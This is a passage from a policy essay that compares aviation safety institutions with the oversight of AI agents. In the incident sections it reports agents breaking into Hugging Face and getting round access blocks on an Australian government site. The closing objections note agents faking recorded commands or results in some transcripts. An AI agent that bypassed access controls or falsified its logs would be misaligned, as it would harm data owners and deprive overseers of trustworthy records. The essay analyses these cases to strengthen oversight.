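| Aviation role | Closest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | Analyst on duty | Often has no authority to halt the agent without permission |
| Dispatcher | None | A second person who must agree to a release and then monitor it |
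| Airline | The marketplace, as deployer | Least is missing, but it may not control model updates |
| Accountable manager | A senior executive, if the company names one | No general duty to name one or give them a budget |
| Manufacturer | Developer and vendor | For most agents, no approval before sale |
| Regulator | Various authorities with limited powers | No single authority able to ground every copy of an agent |

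The regulator has at least partial counterparts outside aviation. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month. But that authority protects personal data, so it would have had little reason to act if an agent had been deleting a company's stock records.

The dispatcher has no real counterpart in software organisations. Some companies require a second engineer to approve a change, as Amazon did for its human staff. But that engineer usually has no duty to keep watching afterwards or to cancel the change if either engineer has doubts.

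A dispatcher at the marketplace could have reviewed the fraud agent's update before it went live at six on Friday. Before signing the release, they would have checked that the hourly alert worked, that an analyst was on call, and that the previous version was ready to replace the new one. If nobody was available over the weekend, they could have held the update until Monday.

An agent may start thousands of tasks a day, so no dispatcher could sign off every suspension. The marketplace would need to reserve the joint release for new agents, updates and wider permissions. This would delay some useful updates, including urgent repairs. The company could let one person release an urgent repair alone, provided a second person reviewed it within an hour.

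### An accountable executive for agents

A company can easily appoint a "head of responsible AI" who writes policies and has no power over the agents. In aviation, such a person wouldn't qualify as the accountable executive. Suppose staff at the marketplace ask for 10,000 euros a year for an alert and an on-call analyst. The person with the final say over that money should answer for the agent. If the head of AI asks for it and the chief operating officer refuses, the chief operating officer is the accountable executive.

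Besides the money, the executive needs:

- Authority over releases: no agent or major update goes live if the executive objects, even if another department has already promised it to customers.
- Staff: the executive can hire the four clerks that a proper round-the-clock review of suspensions requires, or decide to do without the agent.
- Information: the register of agents, the figures for complaints and reversals, and reports of near misses reach the executive without passing through the managers whose work they concern.
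- Power to stop and restart: the executive can halt any agent, gives the analyst on duty the same power, and decides what evidence is enough for a restart.
- Control over suppliers: the executive can refuse a contract that doesn't let the company test or postpone model updates.

Someone also needs the right to ask the executive to explain their decisions. For airlines, this is the regulator. An ordinary marketplace could use its board, which would review the executive's decisions every quarter and take incidents into account when setting the executive's pay. The board would be a weaker check than an outside regulator because it also wants the agent to save money.

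A single executive can be accountable for all the agents in a large company without understanding every one, just as an airline's accountable manager can be accountable for its engines without inspecting every one. The job is to provide enough competent people and act on what they report. As under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, the executive should answer for failing to take reasonable steps, not for a fault that a well-funded, competent team could not have found.

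### Flying with nobody able to intervene

All of this assumes that somebody can take control of the aircraft, and that may change. Gatemand reports in *Helicopter finally flies itself* that a full-size helicopter called Proteus has taken off, flown and landed in the UK with no pilot on board and no control from the ground. Leonardo built it with the Royal Navy as a demonstrator and doesn't plan to put it into production.

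The Law Commission published its final recommendations on uncrewed aircraft on 20 May 2026, and the UK government is due to respond in full within a year. The summary, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), keeps the existing distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous uncrewed flight. Anyone who can intervene is a remote pilot, even if the aircraft normally flies itself. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Even an observer on the scale of AI agents, who has only an off-switch, would probably count as a remote pilot.

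This definition ensures that someone always answers for a remotely piloted flight. On commercial flights, the Law Commission would give the remote pilot the same responsibilities as a captain on board. But automation could let one person oversee many aircraft. Suppose a remote pilot watches 20 drones and each needs three minutes of attention an hour. That fills the whole hour even if no two drones need help at once. The pilot would be legally responsible for all 20 without enough time to exercise that responsibility. The Commission leaves the regulator to decide whether to allow such flights and thinks they would need extra safeguards. A limit on the number of aircraft per pilot, based on tests of how quickly pilots respond, should be one of them.

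For autonomous flights, the Commission would generally move the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, the company that runs the aircraft. The operator could delegate tasks, such as checking seat belts, but would stay legally responsible for safety. The Commission would rewrite duties that make sense only for a person in control. For example, a remote pilot's duty to avoid collisions would become the operator's duty to use an autonomous drone that can avoid them by itself. The Commission would also require flight data recorders.

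The Commission also considered a "flight supervisor", who could be responsible for checks and safety briefings but couldn't intervene in the flight. It made no formal recommendation on this role for passenger aircraft, because too much is still unknown. If aircraft ever switch between remote and autonomous flight, the Commission wants the rules to specify who is responsible before, during and after each switch. Companies that let an agent hand work back to an employee need the same rule. Otherwise the agent may stop working on a case before the employee notices that it is now theirs.

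Accident victims wouldn't have to wait for these questions to be settled. Aviation law already makes airlines and aircraft owners pay for many deaths, injuries and kinds of damage without proof of fault, and the Commission expects this to work for uncrewed aircraft too.

European regulators are also approaching AI in stages. EASA divides aviation AI into systems that assist people, systems that work in a team with them, and more advanced automation that may act without supervision. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed standards for trustworthy AI, covering the first two groups. The EU's AI Act leaves aircraft safety mainly to aviation law, but requires future aviation rules to take account of the Act's standards for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

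EASA has been cautious about taking even one pilot away from the controls. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew the airliner. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and would have nobody to catch their mistakes.

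Pilots' unions want at least two pilots in the cockpit of every airliner throughout the flight. The US Air Line Pilots Association, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations have campaigned together against smaller crews, arguing that airlines and manufacturers are putting savings before safety. The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA's study supports their position for current technology. So does the Lion Air flight on which an extra pilot helped the crew find the right switches. Their case is much weaker for a small drone carrying parcels over empty land, where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone and having a pilot on board would only put someone at risk.

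## How aviation learns from failure, and how far the comparison holds

Aviation has spent decades building institutions that use one crew's accident to make changes for everyone. For example, the rule that pilots must obey a collision-avoidance command over a controller's order began as a recommendation from Germany's accident investigators. They made it three months after the collision over Überlingen, long before they finished their report.

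### Recorders

In 1953 and 1954 several Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight, leaving investigators with little evidence. David Warren, an Australian chemist who worked on the problem, proposed recording what the pilots said. Airliners now record cockpit sound and data such as speed, altitude and control positions, in casings built to survive fire, impact and the deep sea. Searchers recovered the recorders of Air France Flight 447 from the Atlantic seabed almost two years after the crash, and only they showed how the pilots had struggled with the stall.

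Australian pilots at first objected to cockpit recording as spying, and the law now limits what others may do with the recordings. For example, American investigators may publish a transcript of the cockpit audio but not the audio itself.

Recorders can also lose evidence for mundane reasons. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the voice recorder recorded over the event because it kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time. Congress then required recorders that keep 25 hours.

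### Reports from people who got away with it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA started a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports and removing the names. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or for a second violation within five years. NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

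EU Regulation 376/2014 makes some reports compulsory. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority, and must also analyse what happened and follow up on any risk it finds.

The same regulation defines just culture. Employers may not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but they need not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. At the marketplace, an analyst who misread an alert and reported the mistake the next morning would be protected, but one who switched off the alert because it was annoying, knowing that nothing else would catch a fault, probably wouldn't be. Many cases fall in between, and if the employer alone decides them, staff may expect punishment and keep quiet. The regulation therefore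 requires each member state to name a body that employees can complain to.

### Investigations without blame

Annex 13 to the international aviation convention sets the rules for accident investigations. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it may not apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally investigates, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the accident. They should publish a final report within a year if they can. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to tell the investigators how they will respond.

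People speak more freely to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. In the United States, a claimant can't use the investigators' report as evidence in a suit for damages. But courts can still punish people on other evidence, as a Swiss court did after Überlingen.

Airlines must also use a safety management system to look for dangers before they cause an accident. *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) describes the four components of such a system. Each has a rough equivalent at the marketplace.

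| Component | What the marketplace would do |
|---|---|
| Safety policy | Decide who may accept a risk to honest sellers, and who pays for precautions |
| Risk management | List the ways an update could harm sellers before installing it |
| Assurance | Check every week whether the alerts and caps still work |
| Promotion | Train analysts, and tell them about near misses in other teams |

Ziakkas and colleagues argue that the designers of these systems largely assumed that equipment behaves predictably. For AI, they propose adding continuous monitoring and early indicators, such as a change in how often people overrule the software. The proposals are sensible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether they reduce accidents.

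### What the figures can prove

Between 1968 and 1977, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the rate between 2018 and 2022 was one in 13.7 million, which makes flying about 39 times safer by that measure.

The figures can't show how much of the improvement came from recorders, reports and investigations. Over the same period, airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators and devices that warn pilots of high ground. Investigators had recommended some of that equipment, so even perfect data might not separate the causes. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) note in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* that specialists disagree about the causes. Many in the industry credit certification, compliance and backup systems, while the sociologist John Downer credits designs that rarely change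 and have flown an enormous number of hours.

The number of reports is even weaker evidence about safety. Suppose the marketplace's staff report 10 near misses in spring, managers then promise not to punish anyone, and staff report 30 in autumn. The agents may be no worse than before, and the staff may be reporting near misses more honestly.

Comparing countries gives a little evidence. Passengers face a much higher risk in some countries than in others, although airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft, so equipment alone can't explain the difference. But poorer countries also have less money for airports and training, which may also affect safety. The best evidence comes from tracing individual lessons. For example, pilots and controllers worldwide probably would not have settled on the TCAS rule without an investigation and a body able to change the rules.

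### The outside investigation of OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI investigated itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study the risks of AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms they worked under.

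| | Air accident under Annex 13 | Outside investigation of OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The investigators decide | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Time | As long as the evidence requires | Two days on site, which OpenAI later extended to six |
| Access | Wreckage, recorders and witnesses, backed by law | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers, but no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
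| Publication | The investigators publish after hearing comments | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Follow-up | Recipients must answer recommendations | OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope |

OpenAI was more open than this comparison suggests. It had no general legal duty to give outsiders access, but it twice invited the researchers back when the data proved incomplete, and it supplied the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers took no payment and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

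Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the safeguards had worked. These questions matter most for preventing a repeat. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

METR had proposed a more thorough kind of investigation in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what outsiders would need, including the ability to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and interview staff. A company can refuse to give investigators that access, so a law would have to require it.

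### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round the blocks on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and opened files that weren't public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the agency on 10 September. It emailed a public mailbox that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff checked once a day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

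OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner; it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Aviation deals with the temptation to wait by requiring a short early report and a longer one later.

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the news forward by 27 days, to 14 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which would have taken better monitoring by the company or the agency.

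In November the Australian government promised to make such reports compulsory and to set up an AI regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that notification was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The threat of prosecution could make companies more careful, but it could also make them more secretive. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, much as American pilots do.

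### Who has to report an AI incident today

| Rule | Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days at most |
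| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations in charge of personal data | Data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Article 73, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, depends on the postponed definition of high risk. It has formally applied since August 2026, but providers could argue that they have nothing to report yet. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The same amendment put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports about the systems it supervises (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

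The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

These rules mostly apply only after serious harm. In another incident, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident doesn't clearly fit any category in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Reports under the code also go to the authorities and not to the public, so other developers may never learn from them, much as United's warning stayed within the airline.

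In September OpenAI introduced a voluntary system of its own. Any employee may flag a case, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed deadline. These include cases in which OpenAI may have to notify an outsider, so the system sets no deadline for the cases in which a victim most needs one.

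None of the rules in the table would require the marketplace to report that its agent had wrongly suspended 3,780 sellers. Other companies using the same vendor's agent could make the same mistake a week later.

### Three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in a story that Scripps News published as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

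OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave the public no further details.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with it. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

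Just culture wouldn't protect someone who knowingly leaked secrets, but it should protect someone who misjudged what an outside evaluator was allowed to see. It doesn't settle who is right in this dispute. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claims, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that it knows of a more serious breach than the letter describes and that it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

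The dispute does show that METR lacked a legal power that accident investigators have. An airline can't decide what its mechanic may tell investigators, because the law gives them the right to ask. METR was at OpenAI by invitation, so OpenAI's own policies determined whether talking to METR was part of an employee's job or a reason for dismissal. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect good-faith discussion inside the company. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but METR isn't an authority. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified in dismissing the three employees, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An independent body that could see the evidence and publish a finding would help whichever side is telling the truth.

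### The argument from analogy

The case for copying aviation can be put in three steps.

1. Airliners and AI agents both depend on complex automation that people supervise.
2. Flying became safe partly because of recorders, reporting, blame-free investigations and safety management.
3. So similar institutions would make AI agents safer.

The second step is plausible, although nobody can measure how large that part was. The conclusion depends on whether AI agents resemble aircraft in the ways that made the institutions work. A lesson is useful only if someone notices the failure, can find out why it happened, and tells people who face the same danger. Critics of the comparison argue that AI agents meet none of these conditions.

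A developer may replace an AI model before anyone has finished investigating the old one, so lessons about how a particular model reasons will go out of date. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, spend five years researching and testing a component and then don't want to touch it, an aviation expert told Hayes and Skogstad. But many lessons from AI incidents are about how people set an agent up, and these still apply when the model changes. The Replit and PocketOS deletions involved different agents nine months apart, and the same precautions would have limited the damage both times. Developers can also turn each incident into a test that every new version has to pass.

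**Agents have no fixed operating envelope.** Engineers certify an aircraft for a known range of speeds, weights and altitudes, but people can ask an agent for almost anything. One expert in the same study suggested keeping the AI's results within expected limits. The marketplace can do this by allowing its fraud agent only to suspend sellers, and at most 20 an hour. This approach works much less well for a personal assistant with a browser and a payment card, because people buy it for its lack of limits.

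**There are too many deployers for one central reporting system.** If 100,000 companies each reported one near miss a month, they would file 1.2 million reports a year, about twelve times as many as NASA receives from aviation. Most of those companies would have no safety staff to write a useful report. However, their agents come from far fewer vendors, which build on models from even fewer developers. Deployers could report to their vendor, which would group similar cases and pass on the serious ones. The vendor has a reason to play down these cases, so deployers also need a way to report directly to an outside body.

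**Much of the harm from autonomous software goes unnoticed.** Everyone notices a plane crash, but a seller may never learn that software caused a suspension, and nobody noticed the intrusion in Australia for weeks. Aviation has had a milder version of this problem. Many airlines now analyse data from ordinary flights to find landings that were too fast or descents that were too steep, without waiting for a pilot to report them. The marketplace could have staff recheck a random sample of suspensions every week. This works when staff can tell a right decision from a wrong one, which is harder when they are checking business plans written by an agent.

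**Agents may work against their limits.** An autopilot doesn't tamper with the flight recorder, but agents had faked some of the recorded commands or results in more than 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, and better ones would have been harder to find. Aviation has some experience of deliberate harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators still learned what had happened because he couldn't alter the recorders, and agents' logs need the same protection. But reporting and just culture are designed for people who want to avoid accidents, and they do little to stop a participant that is trying to get round the rules. To deal with one, organisations need the methods of computer security, which are designed for use against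 an opponent.

This last objection weakens the analogy most. The others show that the institutions would work less well for agents than for aircraft, but there would still be reason to build them.

### Would good institutions be enough?

Sociologists have disagreed for forty years about whether any organisation can run dangerous technology safely. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity.

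A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to prove the opposite, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations had far fewer accidents than the danger of their work would suggest. They trained constantly, kept backups, took small failures seriously and let the person who knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft waiting to land, had the crew search the deck and commended the sailor the next day.

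Both theories can explain Überlingen. TCAS, an extra safety device, contributed to the accident because it could contradict the controller, as Perrow would expect. The international rule that followed was the kind of learning the Berkeley group admired. Both theories also have weaknesses. Supporters of normal accident theory can count every disaster as confirmation and attribute every quiet decade to luck. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, large budgets and stable equipment, so a company running new software with four analysts may not be able to match their success. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found a series of near disasters that fitted Perrow's account better. He also found that organisations had often hidden their failures from themselves.

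For AI agents, the theories lead to different priorities. If the Berkeley group is right, the marketplace should focus on training its analysts and rewarding those who report mistakes. If Perrow is right, it should first change the system, for example by capping suspensions, delaying irreversible payments, and limiting how many agents can pass work to one another. A single fraud agent with a cap is probably simple and slow enough for good management to keep it safe. Hundreds of agents exchanging messages and acting within seconds have both of Perrow's properties, and no reporting system will react fast enough to stop an accident in progress. Loosening the connections between agents is cheaper than training people to manage them, and it helps even if the Berkeley group is right.

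### What carries over

| Aviation practice | For AI agents | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations separate from blame | Transfers as it is | People protect themselves in the same way in any industry |
| Just culture for staff | Transfers as it is | Analysts and engineers make honest mistakes too |
| Duty to answer safety recommendations | Transfers as it is | It needs only a recipient and a deadline |
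| Flight recorders | Needs changing | Logs hold private data, and agents may try to alter them |
| Compulsory reporting | Needs changing | It has to cover serious misbehaviour that happened to do no harm |
| Investigators' access | Needs changing | They must be able to run the model, because reading its logs may not explain it |
| Safety management systems | Needs changing | Checks must continue after release and restart with each new model |
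| Trust based on decades of service | Does not transfer | A model's record says little about its replacement |
| Certifying one design for its working life | Does not transfer to agents that change often | The certificate would soon describe a different product |
| Operators who share the danger | Does not transfer | The people running an agent rarely suffer from its mistakes |

The last row matters because it affects who reports problems. Pilots report hazards partly because they will soon fly the same route again. An analyst at the marketplace has no such reason to report a near miss, and the sellers who do have one can't see the agent's records. The marketplace could let sellers report suspected faults to whoever investigates incidents, separately from their own appeals, and publish the findings. Many of these reports would be mistaken, but some would come from people with as much reason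 as a pilot to want the fault fixed.
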